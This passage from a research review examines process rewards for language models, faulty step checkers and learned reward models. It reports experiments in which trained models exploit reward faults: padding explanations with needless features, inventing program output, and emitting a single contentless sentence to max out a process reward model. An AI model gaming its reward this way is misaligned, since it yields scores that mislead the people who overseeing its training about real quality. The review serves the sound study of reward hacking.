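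More detail does not help if the model cannot perform the individual step. The same model made no errors on 70 problems with five nested operations on numbers, lists and other non-text data, but got only 25% right when the operations changed strings. Rahmani attributes this to tokenization, since changing a few characters can change how the whole string is divided into tokens.

Some evidence suggests that checking fewer intermediate states lowers accuracy. When Wang and colleagues removed a random fifth of the anchors from the imitation data, average accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.7%. They did not repeat this test with the reward, and none of these studies varies only the number of rewarded states. The best level of detail for a process reward is therefore still unknown.

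### Tracing a program and finding a solution

A model tracing a program has to carry out each line correctly, but the program determines which calculations to make and in what order. Someone proving a theorem or solving a word problem also has to choose which steps to take, and most valid steps don't help reach the proof or answer. Even the A* logs from the maze experiments include dead ends, because A* has to search for a path. Execution rewards therefore test whether process supervision can teach a model to carry out steps accurately, but provide much less evidence about whether it can teach a model to choose them.

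Finding an input that produces a given output is closer to problem solving, and results on it conflict. ExecVerify gave no step reward on these tasks, and its model scored 3 points lower on them than the output-only model. StepCodeReasoner makes the model commit to an input and then trace the program, with a reward for each state. It was about 4 points more accurate at finding inputs than a model trained with an output-only reward, on both CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. Step rewards may help with finding inputs only if they are given on that task.

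Writing a program requires still more choices. After the final stage of training on code writing, Tang and colleagues' model averaged 57.1% if the earlier stage had used step rewards and 54.9% if it had not. StepCodeReasoner scored 64.8% on a different set of coding tests, compared with 63.4% for the model it started from. Other attempts to transfer tracing skill to code writing have done less well. Rahmani cites work by Armengol-Estapé and colleagues (2025) in which models traced programs very accurately but became only slightly better at writing them.

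## Policy rules: exact and faulty step checkers compared

A model that explains a decision, unlike one that traces a program, has to choose which of many true facts mattered. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues used a task of this kind to study faulty process rewards in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026). They trained models on seven rewards, each with a known fault, and scored every response with an exact reward that was not used in training. This let them see when a rising reward meant better explanations and when the model was only exploiting the fault.

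### An exact reward for reasons

The decisions come from policies that allow or block a software agent's actions, such as sending an email. A policy is an ordered list of rules, and the first rule that matches a request determines the decision. Each request has ten features, including the tool, the target domain, the user's role and whether the message contains credentials. Each feature has only a few possible values, so there are 124,416 possible requests, few enough for a program to compute the decision for every one.

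The model receives the request, the full policy and the decision, and writes two to four sentences explaining the decision. A pattern-matching program then lists the features the explanation cites.

Suppose a policy blocks unauthenticated users from sending credentials to a public domain and allows everything else. An unauthenticated intern with two earlier violations tries to email credentials to a public website. The policy blocks the email because the user is unauthenticated, the email contains credentials and the destination is a public domain. It is also true that the user is an intern with two earlier violations, but these facts don't affect the decision.

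A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values determines the decision, whatever the other features' values. A minimal sufficient reason is a sufficient set that stops being sufficient if any feature is removed. The program finds these reasons by going through the 1,024 subsets of the ten features, smallest first. It skips any subset that contains a reason it has already found, and for each of the rest it checks whether all requests that share the fixed values get the same decision.

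Let E be the set of features an explanation cites and U the set of features that appear in at least one minimal sufficient reason. Then

$$P = \frac{|E \cap U|}{|E|}, \qquad R = \max_{m} \frac{|E \cap m|}{|m|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

where m ranges over the minimal sufficient reasons. Precision P is the share of cited features that matter, and recall R measures how completely the explanation covers its best-matching reason. The exact reward is F₁ minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision. The table compares it with two of the faulty rewards on the example.

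| Features cited | Precision | Recall | Exact reward | Sufficiency reward | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The three that matter | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two of the three | 1 | 0.67 | 0.80 | below 1 | 1 |
| The three and five others | 0.375 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| All ten | 0.30 | 1 | 0.46 | 1 | 1 |
| Five others only | 0 | 0 | 0 | below 1 | 1 |

The exact reward accepts different correct explanations, which reference matching usually does not. If the request also broke a second rule, an explanation could earn the full reward by citing the features behind either rule or both.

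However, the reward depends only on which features the explanation mentions, so an explanation that lists the right features but states the wrong rule still gets full reward. The reward also compares the explanation with the policy, not with the model's own computation. The prompt gives the model the decision, so the model doesn't have to reach it. A perfect score therefore shows that the explanation mentions the features the policy uses, but not whether the model would use them to make the decision itself.

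### Seven faulty rewards and an audit

Each faulty reward changes one part of the exact reward. Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues tested them on prepared explanations with known scores, including faithful, incomplete and padded ones. The only model used in this test was the language model inside one of the rewards.

Their main measure is selection error, which is how often the faulty reward prefers whichever of two explanations has the lower exact score. A tie counts as half. A reward that ranks every pair correctly has a selection error of 0, and choosing at random gives 0.5. Ranking matters because GRPO-style training compares responses to the same problem, so adding the same amount to every score has no effect.

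The audit also records the average difference between the faulty and exact scores. Arunkumar and colleagues call a reward optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. The figures below come from policies like those used in training.

| Reward | Fault | Selection error | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 |
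| Sufficiency | Checks whether the cited features settle the decision, ignoring extras | 0.209 | +0.185 |
| Recall-only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 |
| Noise (15%) | Flips whether each feature counts as cited, with 15% probability | 0.192 | −0.060 |
| Coarse categories | Cannot tell related features apart | 0.036 | +0.020 |
| Stale policy | Uses a copy of the policy with one rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 |
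| LLM judge | Has a language model list the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 |

An earlier audit on a single policy gave similar results, with selection errors of 0.504 for the outcome-only reward and 0.208 for sufficiency. It also showed that the number of wrong decisions predicts selection error poorly. Deleting the most important rule from that policy changed 10.1% of decisions but produced a selection error of only 0.042.

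### What the models learned

Arunkumar and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on example explanations and then trained it for 150 steps on each reward, with eight responses per request. They tested it on 96 requests from four policies it had not seen in training. It started with an exact score of 0.731. Where the table gives two numbers, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

| Training reward | Final exact score | Steps with no training signal | Features cited, start → end |
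|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |
| Recall-only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Outcome-only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
| Noise (5%) | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Noise (15%) | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Noise (30%) | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 → 4.2, 4.0 → 5.4 |
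| Stale policy | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 → 3.3, 4.1 → 4.5 |
| LLM judge | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 → 4.2 |

The exact reward raised the average score to 0.871 and taught the model to cite fewer features. Under the sufficiency reward, the model learned to cite unnecessary features, because adding a feature can never make a sufficient set insufficient, so citing more is a safe way to get the full score. In the first run, the final explanations scored 0.940 on the sufficiency reward, while their exact score had fallen to 0.667. One late explanation cited eight features, of which three mattered, and scored 1.00 on the sufficiency reward and 0.55 on the exact one. The recall-only reward has the same weakness and led to the same behaviour.

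The padded explanations became slightly shorter during training even as the model included more features in them, so counting words would not have revealed the padding. SPRING's novelty condition for logic proofs addresses a similar problem by withholding reward from steps that add nothing. Here, the precision term serves this purpose.

Most of the gap between the sufficiency and exact rewards comes from improvement that the exact reward produced and the sufficiency reward didn't. In the first run, the sufficiency-trained model finished 0.204 below the exact-reward average, but only 0.064 of that was a decline from its starting score.

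The outcome-only reward failed because the prompt states the decision and the model only has to repeat it. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight responses got full marks, which left GRPO no difference in reward to learn from. The final score of 0.714 is within the margin of error of the starting score. This task is an unusually hard test for outcome rewards because the model doesn't have to find the answer first, as it does in arithmetic.

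Noise had the opposite effect. Random flips almost always make some scores differ, so every step produced an update. At 15% noise, about 80% of responses have at least one feature flipped. When the eight explanations are equally good, the differences in score are due only to chance, and dividing by the standard deviation turns even small ones into full-sized advantages. That probably explains why a noisy reward wasted so much of the training.

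The stale policy did little harm because its errors mostly lowered the scores of all responses to a request together. Under this policy, one model's explanations scored 0.619 during training, but their exact score on the test was 0.875. Coarse categories also preserved most rankings, but the second run finished 0.065 below the exact-reward average, more than the 0.05 limit that Arunkumar and colleagues had set for a harmless fault.

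The LLM judge did as well as the exact reward, but its job was easy because it only listed the features that an explanation cited, and the exact program decided whether they mattered. The result comes from one run and is weak evidence about judges that must decide whether reasoning is correct. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026), language models had the harder job of predicting whether code would pass its tests. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge came close to training with real tests, but with a 4-billion-parameter judge, the trained model's results peaked early and then declined while the scores the judge gave it kept rising.

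### Are optimistic rewards worse?

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise their results in a formula:

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta \, s \, u$$

In the formula damage = β × s × u, damage is how far a model finishes below the exact-reward average, s is the selection error and u is the share of training steps that produced an update. The best-fitting β is 1.81 for optimistic rewards and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547 = 0.21, close to the actual damage of 0.20. By this fit, optimistic rewards do 2.3 times as much damage per unit of selection error that reaches the model.

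The formula underestimates the damage when updates are rare. It predicts almost none if the model hardly ever updates, but such a model still falls behind one that improves with the exact reward. For the outcome-only run, it predicts 0.07, less than half the actual 0.16.

The difference between optimistic and pessimistic rewards also depends on the factor u. Sufficiency, recall-only and 15% noise have nearly the same selection error and did similar damage, 0.18 to 0.23. The optimistic rewards are worse under the formula because they did this damage with about half as many updates. The comparison also mixes two properties, since the damaging pessimistic rewards were all random and the damaging optimistic ones all had a consistent fault. Separating these properties would require an experiment with a consistent pessimistic fault that a model could exploit.

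Optimistic rewards have a practical disadvantage that the damage figures don't measure. A team using the sufficiency reward would have seen a score near 1 and probably kept the model, whereas noise pushed the reported score below the exact one, so a team would at least have known that something was wrong.

### What replicated

Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with different software and hardware, using Qwen3-4B and another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. They recorded predictions in advance and published the ones that failed. The sufficiency reward again led to more citations and lower exact scores than the exact reward in all ten comparisons, and the score difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of them. It also overrated the explanations every time, by 0.14 to 0.24, compared with 0.31 in the original runs. The outcome-only reward saturated again, and the stale policy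 did no measurable harm.

The size of the damage did not replicate.

| Reward | Damage, original runs | Damage, repeat with Qwen3-4B and a matching set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 0.204, 0.232 | 0.083, 0.093 |
| Recall-only | 0.179 | 0.122 |
| Outcome-only | 0.158 | 0.019, 0.094 |
| Noise (15%) | 0.193, 0.223 | 0.018, 0.012 |
| Noise (30%) | 0.230 | 0.071, 0.068 |

In the repeat, the sufficiency and recall-only rewards did more damage than 15% noise, even without the formula, but the outcome-only reward clearly did so in only one of its two runs. The estimated ratio between optimistic and pessimistic rewards was 3.2, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 10.5, so the repeat supports the direction of the difference but leaves its size uncertain.

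Arunkumar and colleagues tested whether the number of trainable parameters or the numerical precision explained the smaller damage, and neither did. The damage was smaller partly because the exact reward helped less. In the first matching run it reached 0.797 instead of 0.871, and this gap accounts for just over half of the difference in damage from sufficiency. The reason the exact reward helped less is unknown.

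The model's starting ability also mattered. On Phi-3.5-mini, the sufficiency reward did almost no damage (0.017) after a short period of fine-tuning but more (0.087) after a longer one. A weak model may not be able to exploit a fault that a stronger one can, so a reward that looks safe on a small model could fail on a larger one. The researchers couldn't test this above 4 billion parameters because an 8-billion-parameter model did not fit on their hardware.

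### Padding on real policies

The researchers also converted 14 public policies into the same form. These policies came from Cedar, Open Policy Agent and Gatekeeper, which organisations use to control access to software and cloud systems. Models trained only on the artificial policies then explained 80 decisions from five of the public ones.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-4B | 0.717 | 0.800 | 0.728 |
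| After fine-tuning on examples | 0.701 | 0.880 | 0.746 |
| Exact reward, first run | 0.754 | 0.829 | 0.740 |
| Exact reward, second run | 0.750 | 0.804 | 0.745 |
| Sufficiency reward | 0.702 | 0.965 | 0.779 |

The model trained on sufficiency still cited nearly every feature, yet it had the highest F₁. The five policies have only three to ten features each, and about 70% of the features it cited belonged to some minimal reason (precision 0.702). Citing extra features therefore lowers precision only slightly and guarantees high recall. The F₁ differences between models could be due to chance, but the rise in recall over the original model is too large for that.

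Someone comparing only F₁ would have chosen the padded model. This is also a problem for the exact reward, since F₁ is its main component. The program computes the score without error, but on these policies the score hardly distinguishes a precise explanation from one that lists everything.

Training directly on nine of the real policies gave no clear result. Their minimal reasons contain only one or two features, and the original model already scored 0.759 on the five test policies. The exact reward raised this to 0.785, although 85 of 150 steps produced no signal. None of the faulty rewards did damage distinguishable from zero.

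### How much random error training tolerates

Other studies from 2026 reach conflicting conclusions about faulty rewards, partly because they study different kinds of error. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed checkers that make random mistakes about whether an answer is right. Their theory depends on a quantity called Youden's index:

$$J = \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of right answers the checker accepts, the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and J is TPR minus FPR. If the checker accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.6. The average advantage of right answers is higher than that of wrong ones by J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. In theory, if J is above zero, a model with unlimited training reaches the same accuracy as it would with a perfect checker,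 but more slowly. If J is below zero, the model gets worse with training.

Plesner and colleagues tested random errors on short Python problems with Qwen3-8B. When they reversed the scores of whole groups of responses, the average result stayed within one percentage point of clean training at error rates up to 20%, although the loss could be larger given the margins of error. Reversing a group's scores changes the sign of every advantage in it. At a 20% error rate, an advantage of +1.73 becomes −1.73 one time in five, so its average is still +1.04.

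Errors within a group are harder to tolerate because they change which response looks best. When Plesner and colleagues flipped each test result for each response with 10% probability, the final score fell from 0.884 to 0.852. The policy experiment has the same kind of noise. It did much more damage in the original runs, but the 15% noise in the repeat lowered performance by only one or two points out of 100, which is closer to Plesner and colleagues' result.

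The training method also affects noise tolerance. In an early version of the policy experiment, which did not limit the size of updates, 15% noise reduced the exact score to 0.083. Even the exact reward fell to 0.401 in one of those runs, so noise was not the only problem.

It is unclear whether accepting wrong answers is worse than rejecting right ones. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, trained two small models on GSM8K with different rates of each error and concluded that rejecting right answers does more harm. But in the formula they fitted for the larger model, the two errors have almost the same effect, and a moderate rate of either alone is predicted to raise accuracy by about eight points. They ran each setting once, so an effect like that may well be noise. They also found that more responses per problem usually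 helped, but did not fully make up for a faulty checker.

A wrong answer key is more damaging than random flips because it rewards the same wrong answer every time. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter maths model trained on incorrect answers was 8.5% to 10.0% less accurate than one trained on clean data.

### Errors a model can learn to produce

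In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied consistent errors on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models with a checker that compared the final answer with the correct one, and added a fault to the checker. In one experiment, the checker accepted any response that contained a particular word.

When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and mostly continued to reason correctly. When the word was "python", the model learned to write a program and then invent its output. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, gives the resulting accuracies as 64.3% for "Certainly" and 0.6% for "python", compared with 85.6% for clean training. The checker had the same fault in both cases, but only "Certainly" came with a useful way of working. Padding an explanation by citing everything is more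 like "Certainly", because the explanation still includes the right reasons.

Consistently rejecting correct answers did less harm. When the checker rejected every answer written in English, one model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost as usual.

Egashira and colleagues found that the initial error rate did not predict the outcome. Accepting answers within a certain distance of the correct one stalled progress. Accepting them only on one side of it is a smaller fault but gave worse results, probably because the model learned to overestimate or underestimate.

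Arunkumar and colleagues present selection error as a better predictor, but it would not solve this problem. When answers are simply right or wrong, selection error is

$$s = \frac{1 - J}{2}$$

if both are measured on the same pairs of answers. It therefore contains the same information as Youden's index, and would rate the one-sided fault as the safer of the two. Selection error may tell us more when explanations can be partly right, as in the policy task. Even there, an audit can only reveal a weakness that its test explanations contain. This one detected padding because the researchers had included padded explanations.

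Some real faults are hard to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines training on programming problems whose tests accept some wrong solutions. Nearly half of the reward that the faulty tests wrongly gave went to programs with real bugs, but the problem did not grow during training. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their survey that an error's effect depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find it and trigger it repeatedly. They also note that 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family, so the pattern might differ for other model families.

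Without an independent check, a team can't be sure whether its model has found such an error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that, in general, the responses and rewards recorded during training are not enough to detect wrong responses that the checker accepts, because the record would be identical if all the accepted responses were right. A team can still look for a weakness it already suspects, as Arunkumar and colleagues did when they predicted that citations would rise.

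In one of Moya and colleagues' experiments, a small model had to replace every digit in a sequence, but the checker tested only the last two. The prompt contained a wrong answer with the correct ending, and the model had practised giving such answers in fine-tuning. After GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of the model's responses, but only 2.2% of all responses were correct. In separate GRPO runs from the same fine-tuned model, the researchers exactly checked a random quarter of the accepted responses and trained the model away from the errors they found. These runs reached 95.2% accuracy.

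Egashira and colleagues also tried using an exact checker on only some of the steps. Checking one step in ten was enough to overcome most of the faults that had stalled progress, but preventing a collapse required checking every second step. Such checks cost almost nothing on generated tasks, but in most other domains someone has to pay for each one.

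## Learned step judges and machine-checked errors

Arunkumar and colleagues knew the faults in their policy rewards because they had built them in. A PRM learns its standard from labelled examples, so researchers have to test it to find its faults. These faults matter most for reasoning in ordinary language, where no step checker exists and a PRM may be the only practical way to score every step during training. Recent studies have examined what PRMs detect and whether labels from solvers and proof checkers can improve them.

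### Two benchmarks for step judges

Most of these studies use ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 maths solutions written by language models, for problems from grade-school to olympiad level. People marked the earliest wrong step in each solution or recorded that it had none, and the judge has to do the same. If a is the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and b its accuracy on solutions without one, its score is

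$$F_1 = \frac{2ab}{a+b}$$

A judge that accepts everything scores 0. One that finds 20% of the errors and accepts 97% of the correct solutions scores only 33%.

*PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) uses artificial errors, whereas ProcessBench uses errors that models made themselves. GPT-4o wrote the errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, which gave 6,216 test cases in nine categories, including contradictions, missing conditions and redundant steps. The score is the average of two F₁ scores, one for correct steps and one for wrong steps. People scored 83.8, and the best of 25 models scored 68.8.

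Redundant steps were especially hard to detect. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, one of the strongest open PRMs of its size, scored 65.5 overall but only 49.0 on redundancy, where a judge that called every step correct would score about 46.5. A model trained against this PRM would probably lose little reward by padding its traces with redundant steps.

### Changes of wording and changes of logic

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested the same PRM and another from the Skywork family. The Qwen PRM looks for the first error, and a trace's score is its lowest step score. The Skywork PRM estimates the chance of success, and a trace's score is its last step's score. They used GPT-4o to alter thousands of ProcessBench examples, some only in wording and others in ways that should make the solution wrong. The table shows the average change in score, on a scale from 0 to 1.

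| Change | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Solution reworded | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Solution made wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Solution made shorter | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Order changed within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Different numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption added to the solution | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

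Both PRMs correctly ignored differences in style but responded unevenly to changes in logic. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs "function as fluency detectors rather than reasoning verifiers".

The table supports this better for the Skywork PRM than for the Qwen PRM. Changing the numbers in the question doesn't affect the solution's fluency, yet the Qwen PRM's score fell by 0.85. That PRM seems to check whether the text is consistent. The solution contradicts a question with different numbers, but has nothing to contradict when there is no question.

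Some of the altered examples are also debatable. In one, GPT-4o altered a solution about remainders by assuming, without justification, that a and b are both greater than 20. The rest of the derivation still holds if no later step uses this assumption. The results for unrelated questions are also inconsistent. The paper's text describes Skywork as reliable on them and Qwen as mostly missing the mismatch, but its table of averages shows a larger fall for Qwen.

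### Training on a PRM's scores alone

A PRM that ranks most existing solutions correctly can still be a poor reward, because training pushes the model toward responses the PRM overrates. Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on the 2024 AIME, using only PRM scores as the reward. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero.

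The researchers reworded the trained model's solutions to problems from the 2025 exam, without changing the mathematics, to find out what the Skywork PRM had rewarded.

| Solutions | Average Skywork score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.246 |
| Trained model | 0.641 |
| Trained model, reworded | 0.472 |

Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, so the trained model had learned phrasing that the PRM favoured. The earlier finding that wording hardly matters therefore holds for ordinary solutions but not for the trained model's. The other 57% of the gain doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning, since accuracy stayed close to zero during training.

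With the Qwen PRM, the model instead learned to write a single sentence announcing that it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop. That sentence contains no mistake, so the PRM correctly found none. An exact step checker with the lowest step score as the reward would also give this response full marks, because neither reward requires progress towards an answer.

The experiment shows that PRM scores can rise enormously without any real improvement. It provides less evidence about problems the model can solve. A model of this size solves almost no AIME problems, so GRPO had few good solutions to reinforce under any reward, and there was no comparison run with an outcome reward. The "fluency detector" description fits part of the Skywork result, while the Qwen result comes mainly from a fault in how the reward combined the step scores.

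### Using the PRM only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) limits the damage a PRM can do by using it to score steps only when every answer in a group is wrong and the answer checker therefore gives no signal. If any answer is right, training proceeds by ordinary GRPO. Groups with no right answer are common. Before training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model got all its sampled answers wrong on 45.6% of the problems in MATH.

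The table gives that model's average accuracy on six maths tests, after training with the Qwen PRM or without a PRM.

| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer checker only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Answer checker only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of the PRM's step scores, only when every answer is wrong | 26.7% |
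| Separate PRM credit for each step, on every problem | 21.7% |
| Separate PRM credit for each step, only when every answer is wrong (VeriGate) | 27.8% |

Restricting when the PRM applies made far more difference than changing how it assigns credit. Both restricted versions did better than plain GRPO, which suggests the PRM's scores contain some useful information about failed attempts.

VeriGate beat GRPO by 3.0 percentage points on this model and 1.6 on a 7-billion-parameter one. The paper's headline figures of about 20% and 12% are larger because they average relative gains, in which one more solved AIME problem counts as a 50% improvement. On the smaller model, about two thirds of the gain came from one test, and VeriGate led Dr. GRPO by only 1.2 points.

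Agrawal and colleagues also scored responses to especially hard problems with a second PRM that they had not used in training. This PRM was trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

| Training | Score from the Qwen PRM | Score from the second PRM | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of PRM scores | 0.508 | 0.033 | 1.7% |
| VeriGate | 0.201 | 0.142 | 1.6% |

The first model's high scores mostly reflect what the PRM it trained against rewards. It is less clear whether VeriGate's traces are more valid, because the second judge is also a learned model. A step checker could settle this on a generated task.

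VeriGate may also encourage padding. Like the step-by-step version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath*, it credits each step with the sum of the scores from that step to the end of the trace. But it normalises after summing instead of before, so even a step with an average score can add to the credit. Suppose the PRM gives every step 0.8, and one trace has three steps and another six. The first step's sum is 2.4 in the short trace and 4.8 in the long one. After normalisation, the steps' advantages average −0.61 in the short trace and +0.31 in the long one.

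Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to every sum has no effect, and present this as protection against reward hacking. But the proof doesn't cover a phrase that raises every step's score equally, because that would raise the sums more in long traces than in short ones.

### Labels from solvers

One response to unreliable PRMs is to train them on better labels. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that ProcessBench discarded 30% of its annotated solutions because the annotators disagreed about them. The paper's method, FoVer, takes its labels from formal verification tools. Other groups use the same kind of check directly as a reward for logic proofs, but FoVer uses it to train a judge for reasoning in ordinary language.

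Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B wrote solutions to logic problems in formal notation, and the solver Z3 then checked whether each step followed from the premises it cited.

For the other half of the data, Qwen turned grade-school word problems into formal statements and wrote proofs for the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle normally stops at the first error, so the researchers ran it once per step, with placeholders for the proofs of all the other steps. The dataset has 40,000 labelled steps, half of them wrong.

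They then trained the same two models to label steps "correct" or "incorrect". On 12 benchmarks in ordinary language, the trained judge scored seven solutions per problem and picked the one whose weakest step had the highest score. The baseline was the same model without this training. The figures are the percentage of picked solutions that had the right answer.

| Benchmarks | Llama judge, before → after | Qwen judge, before → after |
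|---|---|---|
| **Informal versions of the training tasks** | | |
| Logic (2) | 48.9 → 50.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |
| Maths (4) | 53.0 → 54.7 | 64.8 → 66.2 |
| **Distant tasks** | | |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (2) | 47.8 → 55.6 | 58.4 → 58.4 |
| Knowledge questions without maths (1) | 56.8 → 54.8 | 58.0 → 60.4 |
| Time, object tracking and word sorting (3) | 74.0 → 80.0 | 69.7 → 70.7 |

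Averaged over benchmarks, both models gained 1.7 points on the related tasks. On the distant tasks, Llama gained 5.3 points but Qwen gained only 0.9, and none of Qwen's individual gains there was statistically significant. If the training had taught a general ability to judge reasoning, Qwen should have improved more on the distant tasks too. Still, the Qwen judge did slightly better on average than three existing PRMs trained on maths, none of which matched the untrained Qwen model across these tasks.

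The judges improved much more at recognising wrong steps. Kamoi and colleagues measured this on ProcessBench by how often a judge scores a correct step above a wrong one, where chance would give 50%. The rate rose from 67.4% to 77.3% for Llama and from 75.9% to 85.8% for Qwen. This improvement may not change many selections, because the seven solutions to a problem may all be correct or all be wrong.

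It is less clear whether the accuracy of the labels caused these gains. The baseline models had never practised labelling steps, so even imperfect labels might have helped them. Isolating the effect of accuracy would require training one judge on Z3's labels and another on sampled-continuation labels for the same steps. *VeriBound* (2026) examines theoretically why training on formal tasks should help with tasks that no formal tool can check.

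Exact labels can also make a judge too strict. In one maths solution, a step rounded 5.444… to 5.44, which made no difference to the answer. The untrained Llama judge gave the step a score of 1.00, and the trained one gave it 0.68.

### Planning problems

Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, generated far more data from planning problems, in which a solver must find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Their 11 types of problem include stacking blocks, moving packages and the Tower of Hanoi. From each problem's initial state, their program tries random actions, labels them, takes the best one and repeats until it reaches the goal. This produced 984,974 steps from 14,714 problems, which they turned into English using templates.

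Suppose block C is on top of block A, block B is on the table, and the goal is to put A on B.

| Action | Category | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Move A onto B | Impossible, because C is on A | 0 |
| Move B onto C | The solver will have to undo it | 0.5 |
| Move C onto B | Possible, but wastes a move | 0.75 |
| Move C to the table | Best | 1 |

A label of 0.25 marks a dead end, such as pushing a box into a corner it can't leave. The labels therefore measure both validity and progress. Math-Shepherd estimates progress by sampling continuations, whereas a planning program can calculate it exactly.

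Pisano and Navigli mixed these steps with ordinary PRM training data. The table shows F₁ on ProcessBench and MR-Ben, a similar test that includes science, medicine and logic.

| Other training data | ProcessBench, without → with planning | MR-Ben outside maths, without → with planning |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 30.4 → 44.0 | 4.6 → 18.4 |
| PRM800K | 60.6 → 62.9 | 27.6 → 33.5 |
| PRM800K, Llama model | 46.9 → 49.3 | 25.9 → 35.7 |
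| Data of the existing Qwen PRM | 73.5 → 73.6 | 28.2 → 31.8 |
| None | 18.4 (planning only) | 12.8 (planning only) |

The paper reports an average improvement of 13.4% on ProcessBench, but this is again an average of relative gains, and most of it comes from the Math-Shepherd row. The strongest PRM hardly improved in maths. Outside maths, every PRM improved by at least 3.6 points, which is better evidence for transfer than the average.

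Part of the improvement may come from stricter judging. On the biology questions, the Llama judge found 24.6% of the errors, up from 14.6%, but accepted only 71.5% of the correct solutions, down from 87.2%. This still raises F₁ because the original judge accepted almost everything. The mixed training sets were also twice as large, and no comparison model was trained on the same amount of extra ordinary data. On grade-school problems, however, the Qwen judge trained on PRM800K found more errors (67.6%, up from 58.0%) without rejecting more correct solutions, so stricter judging can't explain all of the improvement.

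Pisano and Navigli also read 100 examples and found that the PRMs trained on planning were better at catching solutions that set up the problem wrongly, for instance by adding a constraint that isn't in the question. They suggest that judging whether an action is possible teaches a PRM to check preconditions.

### Chains with one inserted error

A random action in a planning problem imitates an error in an argument poorly, because the program never works out its consequences. Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a valid chain of logical steps, change one step, and recompute everything after it as if the false conclusion were true. For most types of error, a prover confirms that the false conclusion doesn't follow from the earlier steps. A language model then turns the original and altered chains into prose.

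One chain is about a character named London. Its last rule is that London either grew up near a coast or learned to navigate by sound, but not both. An earlier step established that London grew up far from any coast, so London must have learned to navigate by sound. The corrupted version applies the rule as if it meant "both or neither", which leads to the conclusion that London did not learn to navigate by sound.

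Chi and Wang trained Llama 3.1 8B on these chains and tested it on ProcessBench.

| Training examples | Average F₁ |
|---|---|
| None | 4.1 |
| 5,000 | 10.0 |
| 20,000 | 19.2 |

The increase in F₁ from 4.1 to 19.2 is large in relative terms, but 19.2 is far below the Qwen PRM's 73.5. The increase may also overstate how much the judge learned. Kamoi and colleagues found that untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored correct steps above wrong ones 67.4% of the time, so the model already had some ability that its F₁ did not reflect. Some of the improvement may come from learning when a low score should count as an error.

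The trained judge also helped select answers on seven logic and language tests. Picking from eight solutions, it averaged 59.1% for Llama, compared with 52.8% for the untrained judge. The paper reports an average of 57.4% for a simple majority vote, but the vote's scores on the individual tests average 60.9%, which would put it ahead of the trained judge. On one test, the vote scores higher than the share of problems with any correct solution, which is impossible, so at least one of these figures is wrong. For Qwen, the figures are consistent, and the trained judge beat the vote by 61.5% to 54.0%.

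The inserted errors also make a test for large models, since the position of the first error is known exactly.

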